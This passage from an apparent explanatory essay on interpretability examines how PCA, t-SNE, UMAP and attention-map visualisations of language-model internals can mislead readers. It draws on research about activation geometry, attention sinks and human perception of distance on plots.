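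PCA's guarantee applies to absolute distances, but readers mostly compare distances. They look at how far apart two groups are relative to the spread within each group, and PCA can greatly exaggerate that ratio.

Suppose two groups of activation vectors have 768 entries each, their centres are 4 apart, and within each group every entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With enough points, PCA will choose the line between the centres as its first axis. On the plot, two points from the same group are then typically 2 apart and two points from different groups about 4.5 apart, so the reader sees two distinct clouds. In the original space, those distances are 39.2 and 39.4. The plot explains only 0.8% of the variance, and it shrinks distances within groups by a factor of about 20 but distances between groups by a factor of only about 9.

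The two groups do differ by four standard deviations in one direction, and a later layer of the network could use that difference. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the plot that vectors within a group are much more alike than vectors from different groups. The PCA plot of the genotype data has a similar problem. When de Bodt and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all pairwise distances, the same people formed a disc with only weakly separated populations.

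Plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the frame, which further distorts distances on the page but leaves the coordinates correct. If the data have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, a difference along the second axis looks ten times as large as an equal difference along the first.

### When a few huge numbers set the axes

High explained variance doesn't guarantee an informative plot either. In many language models, the activation vectors have a few enormous entries at a few tokens, often including the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls these values massive activations.

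Even rare, very large values can determine the first axis. For example, if vectors have 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 4,096. If one entry then jumps to 1,000 in one of every hundred tokens, this adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, to the variance, and the first axis accounts for about 71% of the new total. On the plot, those tokens lie far to one side, and all the others are squeezed together.

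Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance the first PCA axis explains in ten language models. In the middle layers, it explained between 70% and 99.9%. Leaving out the first token position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so a PCA plot of that model with 97% explained variance may show little more than which tokens come first in their text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% even without the first position.

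The pattern is common but not universal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large activations in the middle layers needed only one or two components to explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds at every depth.

Delisle and Tan mainly address how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, but their results also show that a high percentage of explained variance can be misleading. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first axis, which is where Delisle and Tan locate the content. A PCA plot could likewise capture a high percentage of the total variance even if its second axis captures almost none of the content.

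The long distances on such a plot are real, as PCA guarantees. But massive activations can be much the same whatever the text is about, so the plot doesn't measure how much two passages differ in meaning. More generally, variance is a poor guide to what matters in a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that much of the interesting information depends on context and that variance alone cannot capture it. It cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour.

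### Horseshoes and waves

PCA can also produce an arch or a wave from data that have no such shape. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses an example from the 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives. It shows that a horseshoe appears when the data have a hidden order, such as politicians' positions from left to right, but only the distances between close neighbours are informative. The paper studies classical multidimensional scaling, which is equivalent to PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

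A random walk produces an arch without any hidden structure beyond the order of the steps. Each point in the walk is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that for a long walk in very many dimensions, the k-th axis accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first axis and 15% for the second. After t of n steps, the coordinate on the k-th axis is proportional to

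(1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

With θ = πt/n, the first coordinate is a·cos θ for some constant a, and the second is (a/2)·cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the plot is a parabola whatever random steps the walk took.

Long distances on this plot are nearly right. The first point appears at about 90% of its true distance from both the middle point and the last point. Short distances appear far too small. In a walk of 1,000 steps of length 1, consecutive points appear less than 0.06 apart, so a jagged path looks like a smooth curve. The bend in the curve has no meaning, because nothing special happened halfway through the walk.

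Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks because researchers using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training had noticed that the first two axes held most of the variance. The paper compares the theory with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and finds that the variance is distributed much as in a random walk with a steady drift. A smooth arch with high explained variance is therefore weak evidence that training followed a curved route.

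The same caution applies to activation vectors that have a natural order, such as those for successive years or positions in a text. Shinn (2023) described the general effect in neuroscience and called it "phantom oscillations". Noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations can all produce waves in PCA, with slow waves on the first axes and faster ones on later axes. In their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the simplest-seeming reading of a PCA plot is often wrong.

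Researchers can check a plot against this pattern, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) did for a network trained on nuclear physics data. On the first two axes, the vectors for even numbers of protons separated from those for odd numbers. The paper distinguishes this split from the waves that noise would produce.

### Axes chosen with labels

Ordinary PCA doesn't use class labels, but researchers often plot activations along an axis that does. They might average the activation vectors for true statements, subtract the average for false statements, and plot every vector along the resulting direction. Or they might train a probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best separates the two classes. Plots along these axes can show a wide gap between classes that don't differ at all.

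Suppose that there are 50 points in each class, and that all the vectors are pure noise with 4,096 independent entries of standard deviation 1. Each entry of a class average then has a variance of 1/50, so each entry of the difference between the averages has a variance of 2/50. The length of the difference is about

√(4,096 × 2/50) ≈ 12.8

Along this direction, the two class averages are 12.8 apart, while the points within each class still have a standard deviation of about 1, so the plot shows two tight groups with a wide gap between them. If we draw 100 new points from the same noise and plot them on the same axis, the gap disappears. The two averages differ only by chance, typically by about 0.2.

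PCA's guarantee still holds here, because plotting along a single direction is also an orthogonal projection. All the points in the example are about 90 apart in the original space, whatever their class. Projecting them onto the chosen axis shrinks distances within a class to about 1.4 and distances between classes to about 12.9, and this uneven shrinking produces the gap.

A trained probe is even more flexible. For almost any 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate any division of them into two classes, even a random one. More data reduces the problem only slowly. Even with 5,000 points per class, projecting pure noise onto the difference between the class averages produces a gap of 1.3 standard deviations. So a plot of this kind is evidence of a real difference only if it shows points that weren't used to choose the axis.

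### Days of the week in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) contains some of the best-known PCA plots of language models. In them, the days of the week and the months of the year each lie in order around a circle.

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped similar sparse autoencoder features into clusters, rebuilt each activation vector from the features in one cluster, and ran PCA on the result. Any explained variance would therefore be a share of that cluster's contribution, not of the whole activation vector. They also chose the axes that showed the circle most clearly, usually the second and third, because the first reflected how strongly the cluster was active. With the first axis included, the shape is closer to a cone.

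A circle can appear in a model that makes no use of it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that month circles in word embeddings follow from a regularity in ordinary text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Their predictions also match large language models. GPT-2 has circles, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as what day is two days from Monday, it answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing would give about 7. It answered 10 of 144 similar questions about months correctly, and guessing would give about 12.

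Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, did much better, with 31 and 29 correct answers on days and 125 and 143 on months. To test whether these models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which each activation vector's position matched its day on a circle. They then moved the vector to another day's position and set its components outside the plane to their averages. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector did.

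Engels and colleagues chose the plane using labels, so the pure-noise problem could have arisen. With all 4,096 dimensions, a fit could place 49 prompts on a perfect circle even if the vectors were random. To avoid this, they first reduced the vectors to five PCA axes, which left only ten adjustable numbers to match 98 target coordinates. A plane from the sparse autoencoder, which did not use the labels, worked nearly as well in one layer of Mistral. These checks and the intervention are much stronger evidence than the picture.

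Some other rings have also passed a statistical test. *Context Is King* (2026) gave eight models prompts that arranged concepts in a ring, then measured how well the distances between the activation vectors matched that arrangement. Models with a better match tended to have cleaner rings on a PCA plot (a rank correlation of 0.93) and to answer more questions about neighbouring concepts correctly (0.83). Eight models is a small sample, but within it a cleaner ring on the plot was a good sign that the distances matched the arrangement.

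The space between neighbouring days is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and found that the points moved towards Sunday and Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same movement in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

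A plot of the circle leaves out 99.8% of the variation between average vectors for different hours, because that variation is at right angles to the circle's plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved activation vectors halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's prediction of an hour, such as when a train leaves, changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane, in the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

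Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the space between two days represents uncertainty. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation vector moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the direction of one day. When they moved a vector around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. However, days of the week are separate categories, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour.

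Most of these plots use short template sentences, which also make the circle look tidier than it is in ordinary text. In excerpts from web pages, vectors for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Much of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.

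### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it must count the characters in the current line. A PCA plot of the model's representation of this count shows a curve that twists like a helix.

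The plot has 150 points, one for each count from 1 to 150, and each point is the average of all the activation vectors with that count. Six PCA axes account for 95% of the variance among these averages, and the paper shows them in two three-dimensional plots. The 95% does not apply to individual activation vectors, because averaging removes most of the variation between tokens with the same count, including differences in word meaning.

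*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes that the averages it plots can lie close to a line even if individual tokens don't. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, just 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among average vectors for different roles. But the components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance when measured on individual chat responses.

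When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional space from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse if the next token was a line break but changed little otherwise. They also took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the part of the activation vector in this space with the average for a different character count. This changed whether the model broke the line. So the model uses these six dimensions to count characters, but neither test shows that the curve has to look like a helix.

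The horseshoe results are a reason to be cautious about the shape, since PCA tends to produce waves from any data with a smooth order. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related effect, showing that many vectors that each resemble only their close neighbours produce ripples when squeezed into a few dimensions. But they think the model itself does the squeezing, because it has to represent 150 counts in fewer than 150 dimensions. They find the same ripples in the cosine similarities between the average vectors, which fall below zero as the counts move apart and then rise above it again.

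The attention heads that detect the end of a line provide better evidence that the model uses the character-count curve. The model represents line width on a second curve. Before one of these heads applies its weights, the best match between points on the two curves has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The weights rotate the curves so that each character count aligns with a slightly larger line width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore responds most strongly just before the line is full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such alignment.

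## How often do readers and authors over-read distance?

People expect things that are close together to be alike, and in daily life they usually are. Wildflowers of one kind grow in patches, libraries shelve books by subject, and supermarkets group their products. Casasanto (2008) suggests that nearness and similarity occur together so often that people learn to use one as a clue to the other. Speakers of English and many other languages also call similar things "close" and different things "far apart".

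### Distance that carries no information

People can judge two words to be more similar when they appear closer together, even if the distance means nothing. In Casasanto's first experiment, 27 people rated how similar in meaning two abstract nouns were, such as "grief" and "justice", on a scale from 1 to 9. The nouns appeared 150, 300 or 450 pixels apart, and each pair appeared equally often at each distance. The average ratings were 3.80, 3.33 and 3.28, so people rated nouns about half a point more similar at the shortest distance than at the longest.

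The effect reversed when 33 people rated how similar two strangers' faces looked. The average rating was 3.87 when the faces were close together and 4.18 when they were far apart. In a third experiment, 80 people rated the similarity of everyday objects shown in pairs of drawings. Those who judged the objects' functions rated close pairs as more similar than distant pairs (6.15 against 5.97), while those who judged appearance rated close pairs as less similar (5.12 against 5.28). Nearness raised the ratings when people had to think about something they couldn't see, and lowered them when they could compare the items by eye.

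Most embedding plots fall into the first category. A dot's only visible properties are its position, colour and shape, so a reader can't check by eye whether two dots stand for similar inputs. Plots that show small images instead of dots may be less prone to the effect, though Casasanto didn't test either kind of plot. The effects were also small, at most about half a point on a nine-point scale.

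### Dots that stand for documents

Distance should influence readers more on a plot, where they have reason to think that position means something. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003) tested this with plain clouds of black dots. They told 44 geography students that each dot stood for a document, such as a news story or a book, but didn't tell them how to judge similarity. Three dots were labeled A, 1 and 2, and the students rated whether A was more similar to 1 or to 2. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 1 (A is much more similar to dot 1) to 9 (A is much more similar to dot 2), with 5 as neutral.

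In one display, both documents were equally far from A, and the average rating was 5.1. In another, document 1 was much closer, and the rating fell to 4.0. A second experiment, with 48 new students, varied the distances more systematically:

| Distance from A to 2, divided by distance from A to 1 | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 |

The students treated nearness as similarity, but cautiously. Even when document 2 was three times as far away as document 1, the average rating was only 1.6 points from neutral, out of a possible 4. The average stopped falling once document 2 was 2.5 times as far away.

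Montello and colleagues also correlated the distance ratios with each student's ratings. The average correlation was 0.43 in the first experiment and 0.70 in the second, where it covered only the five displays in the table. It was positive for 37 students in each experiment, but about a fifth of all the students showed no sign of the expected tendency. Fabrikant and Montello concluded in *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008) that viewers find the link between distance and similarity less self-evident than designers commonly assume. People asked about distance itself clearly took it to mean straight-line distance.

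Display size also mattered. Half of the students in the second experiment saw an image 1.8 metres wide and had an average correlation of 0.83. The others saw one 0.6 metres wide, from nearer the screen, and averaged 0.52. Even the small image filled about 20 degrees of the visual field, whereas a figure 8 cm wide in a printed paper fills about 11 degrees when read from 40 cm away. Readers of a small printed plot might therefore rely on exact distances even less, although nobody in the experiment saw a display that small.

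### Groups count for more than distance

Distance had much less influence when the dots formed visible groups. In one display, document 1 was much closer to A than document 2 was, but only document 2 was in the same cluster of dots as A. The average rating was 6.4, meaning the students judged document 2 to be more similar to A. Sharing a cluster had this effect in every display where A shared one with only one of the two documents, even when the cluster was fairly sparse.

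A row of dots could also make viewers see two documents as related. One or two dots between A and document 1 made no difference, but with three or four, the ratings were 3.8 and 3.4, even though both documents were equally far from A. Montello and colleagues think viewers saw the row as a single object and assumed that its parts belonged together.

Drawn lines had an even stronger effect. *The First Law of Cognitive Geography*, by Fabrikant, Ruocco and colleagues, briefly reports results for networks and regions, apparently from the same experiment with 44 students. When lines linked the documents, the students' similarity judgements followed the links rather than straight-line distance. When the display was divided into regions by topic, the regions also affected their judgements, but less than links did. An author who outlines a cluster on an embedding plot may influence readers in a similar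 way.

t-SNE and UMAP tend to produce compact groups with blank space between them, and the students stopped relying on distance under those conditions. Readers of these plots may therefore over-read the grouping, concluding that points in the same group are much alike and points in different groups are not, even if they never measure the gap between groups. For the impostor data of Bergam and colleagues, that conclusion would badly exaggerate the difference.

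A plot's orientation can also slightly affect how similar its points seem. People tend to see vertical distances as longer than equal horizontal ones, and the students rated a vertically separated pair as less similar than a horizontally separated pair at the same distance (an average rating of 4.4). The orientation of a t-SNE plot is arbitrary, since rotating the layout leaves every distance unchanged, but turning the plot on its side could slightly change how similar readers think the points are.

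### What authors use the plots for

Judging anonymous dots, as the students did, is very different from interpreting one's own research data. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examined published work. They searched major visualisation journals and conferences from 2008 onwards for papers proposing visual analytics methods, which let people explore data through interactive charts. Of the 312 papers they found, 136 met their criteria. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31.

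They then sorted the uses of the plots into seven tasks. They used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which of the four most common methods (t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and multidimensional scaling, or MDS) suited each task.

| Task | What the analyst tries to find out | More suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points resemble a given point | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points don't belong to a cluster | t-SNE, UMAP |
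| Cluster identification | Which groups exist, and how many | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance investigation | How different two points are | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | How distinct the labelled classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster distance investigation | How different two clusters are | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density investigation | How much the points within each cluster vary | PCA, MDS |

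Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as correct if all its methods suited its tasks, as partial misuse if some did not, and as full misuse if none did. Most papers that only needed to identify neighbours, outliers or clusters used a suitable method, but the share was much lower for the four tasks that depend on distance or density. We would expect this pattern if many authors used t-SNE or UMAP by default, because these methods suit the first three tasks but not the other four.

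t-SNE accounted for the largest number of misuses, and UMAP had the highest proportion of misuses to uses. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse, so the proportion for UMAP must have been higher than that.

Many authors gave little sign of having chosen their method deliberately. Jeon and colleagues found no stated reason in 44% of the papers. Some of the others appealed to popularity and called t-SNE a default option. Several cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves overall structure, a claim that later tests have often contradicted. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but a non-convex loss can have many low points, so the result can depend on the starting layout.

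Published warnings don't seem to have solved the problem. Wattenberg and colleagues' widely read 2016 guide to t-SNE and Coenen and Pearce's 2019 guide to UMAP both cautioned readers about distances between clusters. Jeon and colleagues found much the same pattern of misuse when they excluded papers that predated each guide. The guides may still have reduced misuse, since nobody knows how common it would have been without them.

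### Misuse is not the same as a wrong conclusion

The review matched tasks to methods but didn't check each paper's conclusions against its data. An author who says two clusters are far apart because they look that way on a UMAP plot may be right, though the plot is poor evidence for it. Some authors may also have checked the pattern another way, since visual analytics systems often let users select a cluster and inspect its data in other charts.

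Not every misuse involves over-reading distance, either. Under the matching rule, PCA is unsuitable for finding clusters, but the likely error for an author who uses it that way is missing clusters that overlap on the plot. The class separability category covers both how much classes overlap and how far apart they are, and Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE and UMAP show overlap well. An author interested only in overlap could therefore count as misusing t-SNE without having read anything into the distances between classes.

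Some uses classed as correct can also mislead. PCA counts as suitable for comparing distances between clusters, but it can greatly exaggerate how separate two groups are. t-SNE counts as suitable for finding outliers, although Bergam and colleagues showed that it can place extreme outliers among the other points. The settings also affect the result, but nearly all the papers in the review didn't report them, so Jeon and colleagues could judge only the choice of method.

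Some of the coding also required judgement. Where a paper didn't say what its plot was for, the two coders inferred the task from its case studies. Before they discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but they still disagreed about a fair number of classifications.

The review is good evidence that authors often use t-SNE and UMAP for questions these plots are poorly suited to answer, but it doesn't measure how often they got the answer wrong. It also covers only visual analytics, so it doesn't show how authors in biology or machine learning use embedding plots in their papers.

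### Why authors keep doing it

To find out why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use such plots. Six were visual analytics researchers contacted through papers in the review, and six worked in other fields, including computer vision, chemistry and bioinformatics. Five of the 12 had trouble choosing a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five said they didn't know how to choose the settings properly. Four had never heard of any method besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell these three apart.

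Several participants regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism" because reviewers rarely question them. The literature review partly supports this impression, since all the papers with misuses had passed peer review. An author who expects no objection to a t-SNE plot has a practical reason to keep using t-SNE instead of an unfamiliar method they might have to defend.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction about why earlier efforts had failed. They concluded that most of those efforts took the form of academic papers, which gave practitioners little motivation to learn more about the methods. The 2025 version of the study adds that practitioners often find these papers hard to read. The interviews suggest possible explanations, but 12 in one part of the study and eight in the other are too few to estimate how common each one is.

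### How well people read the plots

User studies come closer to measuring actual mistakes, because the researchers know the original data and can check people's answers. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia et al., 2021) used controlled experiments to compare how well people performed four cluster-analysis tasks with plots of the same high-dimensional datasets made by different methods.

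According to Jeon and colleagues, participants identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared densities and the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. These results broadly match the geometry of the methods, and they show that the distortion in t-SNE and UMAP plots makes readers' distance judgments less accurate.

But the experimenters told participants what to judge. A person asked which of two clusters is closer to a third will give an answer, even if they would never have drawn that conclusion from the plot on their own. So the results show how accurately people compare distances when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. Jeon and colleagues' review shows that authors do compare distances, but not how accurately.

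Experience may make people more consistent at judging plots. Lewis, Van der Maaten and de Sa (2012), in *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction*, asked experts and novices to rate the value of scatter plots of seven datasets, made with nine methods. The experts agreed more closely than the novices about which plots were good or bad. This suggests that the experts shared a standard, but people can agree on a plot that misrepresents the data. Rating a plot's value also doesn't directly test whether someone can read it correctly.

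People seem to share a preference for clear groups. Jeon and colleagues cite studies by Morariu and colleagues and by Doh and colleagues (2025), which found that clear separation between clusters was a major influence on which plots people prefer. Authors in Jeon and colleagues' own review said they chose t-SNE and UMAP because visually distinct clusters made the data easier to explain.

This preference could make published plots more misleading than a random sample of plots. An author may try several methods, perplexities and starting layouts, then choose the plot with the cleanest groups. If the settings affect how wide the gaps look, this choice favours settings that exaggerate them, even if the author doesn't intend to mislead. The five interviewees who struggled to choose a final plot were in this position. The studies of preference make such selection plausible, but they don't measure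 how much it affects published plots.

### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

Interpretability researchers use the same methods to show what a sparse autoencoder has learned. Each point on these maps is a feature rather than an input, and t-SNE or UMAP places it according to the feature's direction in activation space. Readers are likely to assume that nearby features have related meanings. Authors over-read the map if they base their claims on the plotted positions rather than on other evidence.

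Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model and placed features from different dictionaries on one UMAP plot. They used the plot to illustrate what they call feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a small dictionary had one feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols), and a larger one had three. Bricken and colleagues examined the text that activated each of the three, so the case for them doesn't depend on their positions in the plot. One responded mostly to digits, another mostly to letters, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

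Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made larger maps for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used the cosine similarity of feature directions to find the features closest to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The nearest ones included other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Features for other parts of northern California were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere in the world were further still. The researchers concluded that distance between the directions roughly matches how related the concepts are. They measured distance in the original space, but judged relatedness from their own reading of the features.

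Their account of features related to immunity relies much more on the plot. It describes how the topics change across the map, from weakened immune systems to particular diseases in one direction and to antibodies and vaccines in another, and notes that features for non-medical kinds of immunity, such as legal immunity, lie well apart from the rest. UMAP is reasonably good at showing that features for particular diseases are neighbours. But it barely constrains the direction from one group to another or the width of the gap around the legal features, so neither is good evidence about the model. The legal features may well be far from the medical ones in the original space too, and a few cosine similarities would show whether they are.

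A more cautious approach is to find the groups without using the map. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), Li, Michaud and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same documents, then coloured the points on a t-SNE plot by group. Features in the same group tended to occupy the same region, such as one for code and mathematics and another for ordinary English. The groups came from activations and the positions came from directions, so the match between colour and position was not built in. They also tested the match on the original directions and compared it with randomised data. Their main claim therefore does not depend on the plot, but the evidence supports only an association between the groups and the directions, not any particular distance on the page.

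Nobody appears to have measured how readers of interpretability research judge maps like these. The document displays of Montello and colleagues are probably the nearest equivalent, since their dots also stood for meanings that viewers couldn't see. If those results carry over, most readers will assume that features in the same cluster are related and will give less weight to exact distances. That would be fairly harmless for claims about close neighbours, but not for claims about how separate two topics are.

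Casasanto found that people rated abstract words as more similar when they appeared closer together, even though the distance was arbitrary. Feature maps often print a short description beside a point, so a researcher who judges from the map whether neighbouring features have related meanings may be influenced in the same way and overestimate how well the map works. Rating the pairs of descriptions without seeing the map would avoid this.

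## Does a bright cell in an attention map mean a large effect?

A bright cell stands for a large attention weight, but the effect also depends on the token's value vector, so the cell alone doesn't show that the effect is large.

### Inside one attention head

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's activation vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j it can draw on:

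score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

For example, scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 16, 3 and 1. These add up to about 20, so the weights are about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

The head also multiplies each value vector by an output matrix, which brings it back to the size of an activation vector. If f(xⱼ) is this transformed value vector for token j, the head's output is

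yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

and the network adds yᵢ to the activation vector of token i. Each token therefore contributes a vector of length αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. An attention map shows only αᵢⱼ.

Suppose that the transformed value vectors in the example have norms of 0.5, 6 and 2:

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
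| Second | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The second token contributes more than twice as much as the first, though its cell is much dimmer, so the map doesn't show which token contributes most.

The last column doesn't measure how much each token affects the model's answer either. Contributions are vectors and can cancel. If the first two pointed in opposite directions, their sum would have a length of only 0.50, and another head in the same layer could cancel that too. Whatever remains may lie in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

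### Weights and norms in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures α‖f(x)‖ instead of α. They applied it to BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens.

Earlier studies found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to two special markers, one at the start of the input and one that separates its parts. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights, but these tokens generally contributed little. In heads that gave the separator more weight, its transformed value vector tended to be shorter (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

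Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions of missing words. They suggested that a head puts its weight there when it has nothing useful to add. The short vectors explain why the changes had so little effect, and how a head could put its weight on the separator without adding much.

For ordinary words, the weights are less misleading than the three-token example suggests. Within a head, the norm of the transformed value vector f(x) typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average. The top of that range is about 1.6 times the bottom, so a word with twice the weight of another would usually still contribute more. But in the most variable head, the largest norm was about 13 times the smallest.

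BERT's transformed value vectors were also shorter for more frequent words (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm), but its attention weights were almost uncorrelated with frequency rank (0.06). An attention map therefore tends to make the contributions of words like "the" look larger than they are.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested their measure on a task with known answers. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match German words with their English translations. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Two established alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Using the norms helped, but the choice of layer mattered far more. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% for weights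 and 60.4% for contributions.

### Attention sinks

Attention heads in large language models often give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern the attention sink. It found that models that discard old tokens to process very long texts work properly again if they keep the first four. On an attention map, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe, because nearly every row has most of its weight in the same column.

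Softmax makes such a pattern useful. Its weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero when it has nothing to contribute. It can, however, put the weight on a token with a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives a simple limit for how much the head can then add:

‖yᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖

where vⱼ is token j's value vector and the output matrix is left out. If a sink has a weight of 0.90 and a value vector a tenth as long as the others, the output can be at most 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 times as long as a typical value vector. The sink supplies at most 0.09 of this, less than the other tokens could supply with a ninth of its weight.

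*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the norm of the first token's value vector (the attention sink) with the typical norm in the same head, for five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model. The sink's value vector also tended to point slightly away from the others. At a ratio of 0.30, a sink with a weight of 0.90 would contribute 0.27 times the typical norm, more than all the other tokens together.

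The activation vector's norm would be a poor substitute for the value vector's norm here. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's activation vector has an unusually large norm, while its key and value vectors have unusually small norms. The token still receives a large attention weight because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes up for the key's small norm in the dot product. So the token that dominates a PCA plot of activation vectors may contribute very little through attention.

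Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models learn sinks because they prevent over-mixing, where repeated averaging across many layers makes the tokens' vectors too alike. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head that puts all its weight on one token can add exactly nothing only if that token's value vector is zero. If the weight is spread over several tokens, their value vectors could cancel instead. When the researchers trained a single head to suppress its output for certain tokens, it learned a sink whose value vector shrank almost to zero.

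However, some attention sinks do have a large effect, and a reader can't tell which ones from the colour of their stripes. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions, and it calls only such sinks "computationally active". *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research arguing that the sink encodes information about the whole input and shapes what the model writes.

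*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces attention sinks across models, and notes that some designs have few or none. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found none in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced softmax with a function whose weights needn't sum to 1. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) presents another design as free of sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed a normalisation step from GPT-2, after which the first token no longer had an outsized activation vector, but the paper suggests that the token may still receive some extra attention.

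### Bright patches in the background

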